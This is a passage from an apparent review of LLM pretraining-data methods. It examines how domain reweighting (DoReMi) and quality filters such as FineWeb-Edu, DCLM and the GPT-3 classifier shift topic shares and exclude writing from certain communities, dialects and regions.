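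A dialect's share of the training data changes in proportion to its source's share. It grows 5.4-fold if the dialect appears only in general web text and shrinks about as sharply if the dialect appears only on question-and-answer forums. DoReMi also cannot separate a community's own writing from writing about that community when both come from the same source.

The obvious remedy is to use finer domains, which Xie and colleagues suggest finding by clustering, but they warn that if the domains are very fine, Group DRO can put all the weight on a small set of worst-case examples. In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) agree that sources are often too coarse, and cite an experiment in which the same mixing method produced better models when domains were defined by topic instead of source. Dividing data by topic would let an algorithm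 respond to a neglected subject, but text in a dialect would still be spread across topics such as sport, cooking and religion. The survey also describes GRAPE, a later method that favours whatever a model is learning most slowly, but if a group isn't measured separately, slow learning on its text is no easier to detect than high loss.

### How far the weights depend on the set-up

Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure on The Pile with a proxy of 1 billion parameters. General web text received 12.0% of the mix instead of 60.6%, and a second web collection, OpenWebText2, had the largest share at 32.9%. Eight of the 22 sources grew in one run and shrank in the other, although the researchers describe the pattern for sources other than these two as similar. PubMed abstracts fell from 8.5% to 1.1% with the small proxy and rose to 14.6% with the large one, so their representation ratio was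 either 0.13 or 1.7. The eight smallest sources together reached only 5.6% with the large proxy, and three of them shrank.

Both sets of weights nevertheless beat the default on all 22 sources. The large model even predicted PubMed abstracts better when they made up 1.1% of its training mix (a loss of 1.44) than when they made up 14.6% (1.55). The larger proxy did worse on every source than an ordinary model of its size, and Xie and colleagues suspect that their Group DRO procedure works less well at larger sizes. For people who write in one of these sources, this means that a technical choice unrelated to the text can decide whether the source's share grows or shrinks.

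The reference model also affects the weights. On another collection, with eight sources, Xie and colleagues ran DoReMi a second time, using the weights from the first run to train a new reference model. The weight on forums fell from 16% to 4% and on news from 10% to 2%, while the weight on conversations rose from 10% to 22%. Although DoReMi does not use target tasks, the new weights resembled a set that other researchers had tuned on them.

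Replications have been less favourable than the original results. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources and compared DoReMi with giving every source equal weight. DoReMi lowered average perplexity by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three cases and raised it by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points in the other three. They attribute the failures to the update rule, which is based only on how far each source's own loss lags and leaves out how training on one source affects the loss on another. If transfer between sources explains the improvements on The Pile, then they come from an effect that DoReMi does not measure.

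Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, ran DoReMi from three starting mixtures on a collection of 2.1 trillion tokens. They ranked 15 methods on tests of code, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge. At the largest scale, with more text than the models could use, the three DoReMi versions had average ranks of 10.3, 12.2 and 13.7, where lower is better. In a second setting, which imitated a long training run where small sources run out and must be repeated, their ranks were 15.0, 9.1 and 10.2. A simple rule that spreads text as evenly as possible across sources and caps repetition did much better, with ranks of 3.8 and 3.7.

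The translation results are the closest these experiments come to testing languages other than English. DoReMi with an equal starting mixture had the lowest translation loss of all 15 methods (1.73) when text was plentiful, but the highest (6.02) when small sources had to repeat. Giving a small source more weight helps only while it has enough distinct text, and DoReMi does not limit how often text repeats.

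By 2026, the developers of Olmo 3 were using many proxies trained on fixed mixtures instead of one proxy with moving weights. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such proxies' rankings of mixtures match those of a 1-billion-parameter model. The rank correlation was about 0.89 or higher for proxies with at least 15 million parameters (1 is perfect agreement), but fell to 0.73 with 1 million. Small proxies can therefore be informative, which suggests that DoReMi's instability comes at least partly from its moving weights.

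In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) directly observed DoReMi's weights swinging sharply during training, because a language model usually sees each text only once and the loss on any one batch is noisy. They also doubt that small experiments are reliable in general, because the ranking of some sources reversed when they increased the data tenfold. However, their own search for weights used proxy models with 1 million parameters, the size that proved unreliable in the *Olmix* tests.

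Their comparison of finished models shows that a developer could change a source's share fifteenfold and hardly see a difference in the average score on common tests. On 17 sources from The Pile, their own method gave Wikipedia 31% of the mix, DoReMi gave it 7%, and RegMix, which fits an equation to many proxy runs, gave it 2%. Models of 1 billion parameters trained on these mixes averaged 48.5%, 47.9% and 48.2% respectively on 13 tests, and one trained only on general web text averaged 47.8%.

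## What educational quality filters do to the mix of topics

A quality filter can change the mix of topics even if developers don't set domain weights. If the filter keeps a larger fraction of pages on chemistry than of pages on make-up, chemistry's share of the training text grows. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, two influential filters from 2024, are open enough for other researchers to measure how much each shifts the mix and how much of its benefit comes from that shift.

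### How the two filters score a page

FineWeb is Hugging Face's collection of 15 trillion tokens of English web text. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they reduced it to an educational version, FineWeb-Edu. They had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, using a prompt that adds points one at a time. A page earns the first point for having some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements, and the second for material that bears on education but may be superficial or disorganized. The third requires coherent text that introduces "key concepts relevant to school curricula". The last two go to pages that could serve as a textbook chapter or a lesson for schoolchildren. Penedo and colleagues aimed the prompt at school-level knowledge to avoid favouring highly technical pages, such as scientific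 abstracts.

Rating every page this way would have cost too much, so they trained a small model to predict the ratings. It converts a page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and adds those numbers together after multiplying each by a learned weight. They rounded the total to a whole number and kept pages that scored 3 or more, leaving 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. This cut-off gave the best balance between results on knowledge and reasoning tests and results on other tests, such as HellaSwag. Models trained on the filtered text scored 37% instead of 33% on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many academic subjects, and 57% instead of 46% on ARC, a set of science exam questions.

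Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built the DCLM filter without ratings, by training a simple classifier to tell a reference collection from other text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. The reference collection is mostly conversations with GPT-4, along with answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. This classifier worked better than the others they tried, and they found human judgments of quality little use in choosing training text. The filter for GPT-3 worked on the same principle with a different reference collection.

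Both filters apply one cut-off to pages on every topic, so a topic whose pages tend to score low loses more of its text than average and has a representation ratio below 1.

### Topic shares before and after filtering

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebOrganizer to measure these ratios. The scheme gives each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial. Wettig and colleagues used a large language model to label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels. On pages where the large model was confident, the topic classifier agreed with it 93.5% of the time. They then labelled 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text and kept the roughly 30 billion tokens that each filter scored highest. The table shows some of the topics, with representation ratios in brackets.

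| Topic | Share before | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% (0.2) | 8.8% (1.1) |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% (1.1) | 12.4% (1.6) |
| Finance and business | 7.5% | 3.7% (0.5) | 5.9% (0.8) |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% (0.2) | 3.8% (0.5) |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% (2.2) | 7.6% (1.2) |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 3.0% (0.5) | 2.4% (0.4) |
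| Literature | 4.9% | 5.9% (1.2) | 7.7% (1.6) |
| Social life | 4.8% | 1.3% (0.3) | 4.4% (0.9) |
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% (1.7) | 5.7% (1.2) |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% (3.8) | 8.4% (2.0) |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% (0.2) | 4.7% (1.5) |
| Fashion and beauty | 2.4% | 0.3% (0.1) | 0.7% (0.3) |
| History | 2.3% | 9.0% (4.0) | 3.2% (1.4) |
| Industrial | 1.7% | 2.4% (1.4) | 0.8% (0.5) |

Each filter passed about 15% of all tokens. At that overall rate, the FineWeb-Edu filter kept about 58% of the text on science and technology but only about 2% of the text on fashion and beauty. A topic's size did not determine whether its share grew or shrank. History, one of the smaller topics, quadrupled its share, while entertainment, the largest, lost four fifths of its share.

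Penedo and colleagues found much the same pattern by another method. They grouped pages from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu into clusters and compared the clusters' sizes. Education and history gained the most in FineWeb-Edu, while business, entertainment and travel shrank.

The format labels are more informative about who is writing. People usually write in their own words, without an editor, in personal blogs, comment sections, user reviews and personal "about" pages. Together these formats made up 34.2% of the text before filtering, 21.0% after the FineWeb-Edu filter and 40.0% after the DCLM filter. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the share of encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2%. If speakers of a minority dialect use it mostly in informal writing, FineWeb-Edu probably removes more of their text than DCLM does, though the format labels don't record dialect.

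The shift in topics also affects which words appear alongside mentions of groups of people. In a sample of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues found that names of religions often appeared with the vocabulary of dating sites. This was less common in FineWeb-Edu, where "man" was associated with words such as "king" and "war", and "woman" with "pregnancy", "cancer" and "mother", as one might expect from pages on history and health.

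### MMLU and HellaSwag call for different topics

Whether a topic should get more weight depends on the benchmark. Wettig and colleagues used a version of RegMix to look for the best mix of topics for MMLU and for HellaSwag. RegMix uses proxy runs to predict how different mixes will perform, then searches for the best one. They trained 512 proxy models of 50 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each and measured each model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark questions. They did the same for formats.

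The search capped each topic at 6.5 times its original share so that no text would have to be repeated. To check the predictions, Wettig and colleagues held back 50 of the topic mixes. The predicted ranking of these mixes correlated with the real one at about 0.9.

| Topic | Original share | Best mix for MMLU | Best mix for HellaSwag | Best mix for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% | 25.5% |
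| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| History | 2.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 10.9% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 0.1% | 12.3% | 4.5% |
| Fashion and beauty | 2.4% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Literature | 4.9% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Industrial | 1.7% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

The two tests have opposite effects on the selection of the first six topics. Science, history and health help a model answer exam questions, while home, hobbies and fashion help it predict everyday scenes. Adding a second test to the target kept some topics, such as sports and fashion, from being almost entirely excluded. It did not help literature, a category that includes philosophy and linguistics, because literature does not raise scores on either test.

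FineWeb-Edu's topic mix resembles the best mix for MMLU, and its scores reflect this. In the experiments of Wettig and colleagues, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored higher on MMLU than one trained on random pages (34.3% against 30.3%), but lower on HellaSwag (56.0% against 57.5%). Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, also found that the FineWeb-Edu filter clearly helped on exam questions but did little for other abilities, such as language understanding.

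### How much of the gain comes from the mix

A quality filter changes the mix of topics and formats, and it also selects particular pages within each one. To separate the two effects, Wettig and colleagues gave each topic and format the share it had after filtering, but filled that share with randomly chosen pages. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each and averaged their accuracy on nine tests.

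| Training text | Average accuracy | Part of the filter's gain | Perplexity on unfiltered web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 51.6% | – | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2% | 100% | 14.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu's topic mix only | 52.4% | 29% | 12.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu's topic and format mix | 53.8% | 84% | 12.9 |
| DCLM filter | 55.1% | 100% | 14.0 |
| DCLM's topic mix only | 51.8% | 9% | 12.2 |
| DCLM's topic and format mix | 52.8% | 35% | 12.5 |

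Most of FineWeb-Edu's advantage on these tests therefore seems to come from training on more science articles and fewer product pages rather than from finding the best page on each subject. The topic mix alone accounted for only 29% of the gain. The 84% figure is also imprecise because it compares two small gains, 2.2 and 2.6 points. If the copied mix had scored half a point lower, the figure would have been about 65%.

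By contrast, only about a third of DCLM's gain came from its mix of topics and formats, so most of the gain came from its choice of pages within each domain.

The perplexity column matters more for people whose writing the filters remove. Copying FineWeb-Edu's mix brought most of the gain in accuracy but only about a third of the rise in perplexity on ordinary web text. The rest of the rise came from the choice of pages within each topic and format, which added 0.4 points of accuracy. A filter could therefore make the model worse at predicting how most people write online even if it left every topic's share unchanged.

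### Setting the shares first and filtering second

If a single cut-off causes the shift in topics, developers can use a different cut-off for each domain. Wettig and colleagues decided how many tokens to take from each combination of topic and format, then used the quality filter only to rank pages within each combination. When a combination had too little text, they took all of it and drew more from the others.

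Adding this step to the FineWeb-Edu filter raised average accuracy from 54.2% to 56.2%. Accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 56.0% to 62.5%, while MMLU stayed almost level at 34.2%. The shares had been tuned to these two tests, but the other seven also improved, by 1.6 points on average. With the DCLM filter, average accuracy rose from 55.1% to 56.1%, and the seven other tests gained about 0.7 points. These results show that overriding a filter's topic preferences can increase accuracy on common tests.

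The experiment did not preserve the original topic shares, however, because Wettig and colleagues used the mix that worked best for MMLU and HellaSwag together. A single FineWeb-Edu cut-off kept about 18% of the text on literature, but the tuned mix required only about 4%. The tuned mix also required about 93% of the science text, so the quality filter could reject very little of it. For home and hobbies, the fraction rose from about 8% to 28%.

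A developer who wanted to preserve topic shares could keep the best 15% of pages in every topic, which would give each topic a representation ratio of 1. Wettig and colleagues did not test this method, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. Accuracy could be lower than with the tuned mix, because that mix gave science six times its original share.

Using the tuned mix with no quality filter may suit minority writers better, because every page within each combination of topic and format has the same chance of selection, whatever its style. A model trained this way averaged 54.6% accuracy, slightly more than with the FineWeb-Edu filter alone but 1.6 points less than with the mix and filter together. Its perplexity on ordinary web text was 12.6, compared with 13.8 for the mix and filter together and 14.7 for the filter alone.

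### What the scores respond to

Within a topic, style affects a page's score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose by more than 0.4. About 6% of the pages (7% according to the abstract) crossed FineWeb-Edu's cut-off of 3 only after the rewrite. In another test with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subjects, scores rose in every subject.

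The rubric explains some of this. It withholds points for advertising, disorganized text and incoherent writing, and a rewrite in Wikipedia's style would probably remove all three. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked people to apply the same rubric to 100 documents, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a language model's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages. Still, it suggests that the language model's ratings were too high before any small classifier was trained to copy them.

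A chatty or personal explanation is likely to score lower than an encyclopedia entry with the same facts. The experiment did not include dialects, so it doesn't show how large the penalty is for a page such as a gardening guide in African American Language (AAL). An increase of 0.3 points on a scale of 0 to 5 leaves most rejected pages well below the cut-off, so style decides the outcome only for pages already close to it.

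DCLM's scores come from comparison with a reference collection, and Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple, examine what such a comparison selects. If the classifier trains on equal amounts of reference text and web text and learns perfectly, its score for a kind of page is

score = share of the reference ÷ (share of the reference + share of the web)

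A page's rank therefore depends on how much more common that kind of page is in the reference data than on the web.

| Kind of page | Share of the reference | Share of the web | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular science | 2% | 1% | 0.67 |
| Logic puzzles with solutions | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.91 |
| Diaries in a minority dialect | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 |

The puzzles rank above popular science even though they are rarer in both collections. A page's score falls when its kind of text is even rarer in the reference than on the web, but rarity on the web alone does not lower it. Such a filter can therefore favor a subject that few people write about if the designers' reference happens to cover it well, but it will lower the scores of pages in a dialect that hardly appears in conversations with GPT-4.

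Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on pages selected with five different references, one of which combined the two collections behind DCLM. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on science questions, but with most references it eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference text itself. This happens because the formula gives the highest scores to pages that resemble the parts of the reference least like the web, so the training text becomes less like the other parts. When the researchers divided one reference into tenths by score, predictions improved steadily only for the top-scoring tenths and became much worse for the lowest. Adding some of a community's writing to the reference may therefore help that community little if the writing resembles ordinary web pages.

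Nait Saada and colleagues found that their classifiers also picked up accidental features. One classifier, whose reference set contained mostly short texts, gave high scores to short web pages. They conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad pages at scale, rather than by finding a small set of excellent ones. If so, developers could use looser cut-offs and keep a wider range of topics and styles. Their results only partly support this, because accuracy on science questions usually kept rising as the filter became stricter, and they found no clear rule for the best cut-off. They did not measure topic shares or test the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

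### Losses inside a broad topic

Measurements of topic shares can miss the subjects most at risk. Wettig and colleagues wanted every topic to make up a reasonable part of the web, so they merged rarer subjects into broader ones. Their "industrial" topic covers agriculture, mining, manufacturing, utilities and construction, and "history" includes geography and archaeology. They acknowledge that reducing the web to a few categories "can obscure important phenomena" and suggest dividing the topics further.

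The share of industrial text rose from 1.7% to 2.4% under the FineWeb-Edu filter, but this growth could hide a decline in a subject within the category. For example, if agriculture had fallen from 0.4% to 0.2% of all text while the other industrial subjects grew from 1.3% to 2.2%, the category would have grown by the same amount. Similarly, the growth in text on religion could hide a decline in text about small faiths.

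Penedo and colleagues compared models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by their perplexity on Wikipedia articles, grouped by subject. FineWeb-Edu improved the result for engineering, from 14.9 to 13.9, but worsened it for agriculture, from 13.9 to 15.0. The agriculture result hints that filtering removed farming text, but it could also reflect a change in the style of that text, and they did not count farming pages before and after filtering. Their chart of topic changes can't show which explanation is right, because it omits any topic whose share moved by less than half a percentage point, so a subject that made up 0.4% of the text could disappear without appearing on the chart.

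Speakers of a dialect write about many topics, so even a much finer list of topics would not reveal the dialect's loss. Penedo and colleagues also tested their models on tweets labeled as African American or white in a research collection. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised perplexity from 247 to 575 on the African American tweets and from 99 to 192 on the white tweets. Some increase for both groups is expected because tweets are very different from school lessons, but the ratio between the two groups also rose, from 2.5 to 3.

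## Quality filters and the social origin of writers

Two audits connected pages with their writers to study whose pages quality filters drop, something that counting topics can't show. One used American high school newspapers, which census data can link to a neighbourhood, and the other used websites whose owners describe themselves. The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites both as evidence that quality filters exclude certain communities as well as certain subjects.

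### How the GPT-3 filter chose pages

Both audits tested a copy of the filter for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes the filter as a classifier that gives each page a score s between 0 and 1. Pages score higher the more closely they resemble the reference collection of Wikipedia, books and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

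OpenAI did not apply a fixed cut-off. For each page, its program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − s. The chance of keeping a page works out as

(2 − s)^(−α)

where a larger α makes the filter stricter. *The Pile* (2021) describes a copy of the filter with α set to 3. At that setting, a page that scores 0 has a 12.5% chance of survival and a page that scores 0.9 has a 75% chance. With α at 9, the chances would be 0.2% and 42%. The same gap in scores therefore costs low-scoring writers more under a stricter filter. Overall, the copy kept 24% of the web text at the first setting and 6% at the second.

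### Newspapers from 1,410 high schools

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from its published description, using an open copy of WebText. In that copy, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, and the largest contributors are news outlets such as the BBC and The Guardian. The researchers therefore expected the filter to favour school newspapers from wealthier areas, which would read more like professional journalism.

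They scored 910,000 articles published by 1,410 high schools between 2010 and 2019. From school records and the census, they took each school's size and type, the home values and share of adults with a degree in its ZIP code, and the rural share of its county's population. For the 968 schools with suitable data, they used a linear regression to estimate how the average score changes with each feature when the others stay fixed. The table lists the statistically significant changes, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

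| Difference between two schools | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely urban instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| All local adults have a degree instead of none | +5.9 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |
| Local homes worth twice as much | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |

Each effect is modest for realistic differences between schools, but the effects add up. For example, one school might have 250 students and be in a county that is 80% rural, where 15% of local adults have a degree and a typical home costs $100,000. Another might have 2,000 students and be in a county that is 5% rural, where 65% of local adults have a degree and a typical home costs $800,000. The regression predicts that the second school's articles will score about 13 points higher on average.

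Gururangan and colleagues published scores but not retention rates, and the effect of those scores on a corpus depends on how strict the filter is. When α is 3, an article that scores 0.36 has a 23% chance of being kept, compared with 18% for an article that scores 0.23. With a stricter filter, where α is 9, the first article is twice as likely to be kept as the second, at 1.2% compared with 0.6%.

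The features in the regression explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and the evidence on wealth is the weakest. Home values were no longer statistically significant when the researchers added either the racial make-up of each school or the Republican share of the 2016 vote. Adding the vote share also made the rural effect insignificant, because Republican voting and rural areas overlap too closely for the regression to separate them. The effects of education and school size remained significant in both versions. The 2026 review summarizes the study as showing a preference for wealthy, educated and urban areas, but of these three, only education remained significant in every version.

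The shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect. This result is weak evidence about the effect of dialect, since school newspapers are probably written mostly in standard English. Deas and colleagues later tested 16 filters on African American Language (AAL) directly.

All the schools in the sample used the same website template, so the sample probably misses the poorest schools, which may have no online newspaper, and the richest, which may run their own sites. The researchers suspect that including these schools would strengthen the pattern, but had no data to check this.

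### Scores, facts and literary prizes

Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three other standards of quality to check whether some schools scored lower because their writing was worse.

The first comparison used about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate unreliable. The scores of the two sets did not differ significantly. An article falsely reporting that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93.

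They also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The filter's scores hardly correlated with the examiners' marks (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They varied widely with the essay question, averaging 0.74 for essays on whether advertisements exaggerate and 0.04 for essays on whether ideas matter more than facts. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than prize-winning nonfiction and novels, and also lower than a collection of self-published fiction.

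These results cast more doubt on the word "quality" than on the filter itself, because a classifier that lets false news through may still select text that improves a model's test scores. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) makes this distinction explicit by defining quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, "not intrinsic document quality". Even by that definition, stricter filtering is not always better. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) applied a GPT-3-style filter at several strengths and found that very aggressive filtering made the resulting models worse at other tasks.

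### Ten filters on 10.3 million websites

*AboutMe* is much broader than the school study, which covers one country, one kind of writing and one filter. Lucy and colleagues paired each website's "about" page with a random page from the same site and ran ten filters on the random page. About 2.6 million of the sites belong to individuals and 7.7 million to organizations. The researchers used a language model trained on hand-labelled sentences to find statements such as "I am a designer", and analysed the 780 roles that appeared on at least 1,000 sites. They also grouped the sites into 50 topics and assigned 63% of the sites to a country.

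Five of the filters score a page by comparing it with reference text:

- the rebuilt GPT-3 classifier;
- a classifier that uses pages linked from Reddit, as in The Pile;
- a classifier that uses pages cited by Wikipedia, as for Meta's first Llama model;
- a classifier that uses Wikipedia itself;
- a small language model trained on Wikipedia, which measures each page's perplexity, as in Meta's CCNet pipeline.

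A sixth filter is the set of rules DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model and the MassiveText corpus. The other four filters estimate whether a page is in English.

Because developers choose different cut-offs, Lucy and colleagues simulated two extremes for most of the filters, either keeping only the top-scoring tenth of all pages or removing only the lowest-scoring tenth. The table shows the percentage of each category that a filter kept in the first case and removed in the second. If a filter treated every category alike, every figure would be 10%.

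| Filter | Topic kept most | Topic removed most | Role kept most | Role removed most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt GPT-3 classifier | news and media, 27% | homes, 21% | correspondent, 38% | home inspector, 33% |
| Reddit-link classifier | news and media, 32% | real estate, 20% | game developer, 43% | home inspector, 31% |
| Wikipedia-citation classifier | news and media, 28% | blogs, 21% | correspondent, 32% | quilter, 25% |
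| Wikipedia classifier | research and universities, 26% | cleaning and repair, 22% | laureate, 35% | wedding planner, 21% |
| Wikipedia perplexity | law, 24% | women's fashion, 24% | law clerk, 30% | jewellery designer, 17% |
| fastText English filter | blogs, 22% | women's fashion, 21% | Christian, 32% | lighting designer, 19% |

The strict version of the GPT-3 classifier keeps correspondents' pages at 3.8 times the rate for the whole pool (a representation ratio of 3.8). The mild version keeps 67% of home inspectors' pages and 90% of the whole pool, a ratio of 0.74.

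The filters often disagree. The Wikipedia classifier places 33% of sopranos' pages in its top tenth, but the fastText language filter places 14% of their pages in its bottom tenth. That is only slightly more than the 10% an even filter would remove, but a pipeline that used both filters would partly undo its preference for these pages. The reverse happens to people who describe themselves as "mummy". The Wikipedia classifier puts 18% of their pages in its bottom tenth, and fastText puts 29% in its top tenth. The rebuilt GPT-3 classifier puts 16% of blog pages in its top tenth and another 16% in its bottom tenth, so an average score for blogs would hide losses among some bloggers.

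Quality filters that use the same reference text can still rank topics differently. Across the 50 topics, the scores from the Wikipedia classifier and from Wikipedia perplexity have a rank correlation of only 0.38. The perplexity scores correlate much more strongly with those of the fastText English filter (0.86).

Occupational status has a small effect. All five reference-based filters gave somewhat higher scores to roles that Americans rate as more prestigious, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23, so prestige accounts for less than 6% of the variation between roles. Salary had a significant effect only for the perplexity filter and the Gopher rules.

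### Losses by region

The regional losses come mainly from language identification. CLD2, one of the English filters, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. The Gopher rules showed a smaller gap, removing 31% of East Asian pages and 26% of Northern European ones.

The low scores of East Asian sites partly reflect their topics. About 29% of these sites were in a topic dominated by industrial equipment, which makes up only 2.4% of the collection and scores badly on most filters. Lucy and colleagues therefore ran a regression for each filter that produces a score, with controls for topic, page length, region, type of owner, and whether the site came from one of five mainly English-speaking countries. Asia still had the lowest scores of any region on all four English filters.

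When the published coefficients are added together, the English filters score a British site between 0.10 and 0.26 standard deviations higher than an Asian site with the same topic, length and type of owner. The rebuilt GPT-3 classifier scores the British site 0.07 standard deviations lower. A developer who audited only that classifier would therefore miss the lower scores that the English filters give Asian sites.

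Lucy and colleagues examined paragraphs that the language filters had labelled as non-English. Some were in English but had been mislabelled because they contained many names of products, people or places. Others were in another language, often because the page repeated its text in translation or mixed languages. Developers usually score a page as a whole, so a Chinese translation can cause the English version on the same page to be removed too.

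A country's total economic output did not predict how many of its pages the filters removed. Three filters showed weak correlations, but these disappeared when the researchers left out China, which has a very large economy and often lost the most pages. The regional figures probably understate the total loss, because the collection excluded pages with a fastText English score of 0.5 or less from the start.

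### Separating writers from topic, length and style

A classifier scores only a page's text, so a writer's background can affect the score only through features of that text. In a separate analysis of 10,000 student opinion articles, Gururangan and colleagues measured several such features at once. Compared with articles about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher and those about sport 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

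Those effects are much larger than the differences between neighbourhoods, and the regression on schools does not control for any of them. If the second school in the invented example published articles 2.8 times as long as the first school's, length alone could explain the whole 13-point gap. The study shows that articles from some places score lower, but not whether the cause is subject, length or the way the students write.

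A rural student's article is missing from the corpus whether the filter removed it for its topic or its style, so the cause makes no difference when measuring representation, but it does matter when choosing a remedy. A separate cut-off for each topic would help if rural students' articles score low because of their subjects, but it would do little if the filter penalizes their style.

*AboutMe* has better controls for region than for occupation. Its regressions include topic and length, which both have strong effects. For example, the rebuilt GPT-3 classifier scored news sites about one standard deviation above cleaning and repair services of the same length. But Lucy and colleagues took each site's topic from its self-description, so the label may not fit the page they filtered. They didn't control for style or layout, and the results by occupation have no controls, so correspondents may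 do well simply because they publish news.

In another of their tests, for roles with high average scores, pages that used more of the role's typical vocabulary scored higher. For roles with low average scores, such vocabulary either did not help or lowered the score. This also suggests that the filters respond to the subject matter of the work. The Wikipedia-style rewrites by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz are a cleaner test of style, but that study had no information about the writers.

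### Advertisements and boilerplate

A developer could reply that the filters are working as intended. Much of the web consists of advertisements, menus and product lists, and if people in some occupations publish more of this material, the filters should remove more of their pages.

*AboutMe* supports much of this reply. The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites but only 19% from law sites. Most of the rejected pages had fewer than 50 words, contained repeated text, or lacked common English words such as "the" and "of". Lucy and colleagues read random pages from heavily filtered topics and found product names and specifications that had probably accompanied pictures. Jewellery designers lost 42% of their pages to these rules, but if those pages held only a few words each, they lost a much smaller share of their writing.

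The rebuilt GPT-3 classifier put 15% of individuals' pages in its top tenth, compared with 8% of organizations' pages. Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to prefer the polished prose of organizations. Organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, even within the same topic.

But the reply does not explain the results for school newspapers, where the filter was scoring students' articles, or the low scores for prize-winning poetry. It also fails for English pages that a language filter mistakes for another language. A high score does not mean that a page is harmless either, since *What Are They Filtering Out?* found that quality filters leave most toxic text in place.

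Even simple rules can remove a lot of valuable text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that MassiveText's rules, at their usual thresholds, would remove 80–88% of the web text on science, code and mathematics, about 1.8 trillion tokens or 13% of the distinct text in the training mixture. The developers judged much of it to be good technical material and wrote different rules for each domain. They had a strong reason to look for technical text, but there may be nobody checking whether filters remove text about a hobby or from a small community.

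Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether a quality classifier's score measures how clean a text is. They reasoned that if one text is a cleaner version of another, a model trained on the clean text should sometimes predict the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text. This happened when they made text dirty by scrambling the words in some documents, but not consistently when they ranked web pages by the classifier's score. They conclude that the score reflects similarity of style or subject more than cleanliness.

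### Which audited filters remain in use

Developers have largely stopped using GPT-3's reference collection. Li and colleagues tested a similar mix for DCLM but chose their chatbot-based reference instead. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a wider shift from rules and perplexity towards classifiers trained on a language model's ratings, as FineWeb-Edu's is. The figures for correspondents and home inspectors therefore apply to an outdated filter. DCLM still compares pages with a chosen reference, but the same occupations may not gain or lose under the new one.

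Perplexity filtering is still used. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French models, combined CCNet's perplexity ratings with a newer quality classifier to select French pages. It discarded every page in the worst perplexity group, whatever the classifier's rating.

The Gopher rules are still common. *From Data to Device* (2026) applies rules modelled on them to German text, and *MoganBert-TR* (2026) does the same for Turkish. Some developers have changed the thresholds, so the share of pages each rule removed in *AboutMe* won't carry over exactly to their datasets. Penedo and colleagues, for example, allowed only half as much text in duplicated lines as MassiveText did.

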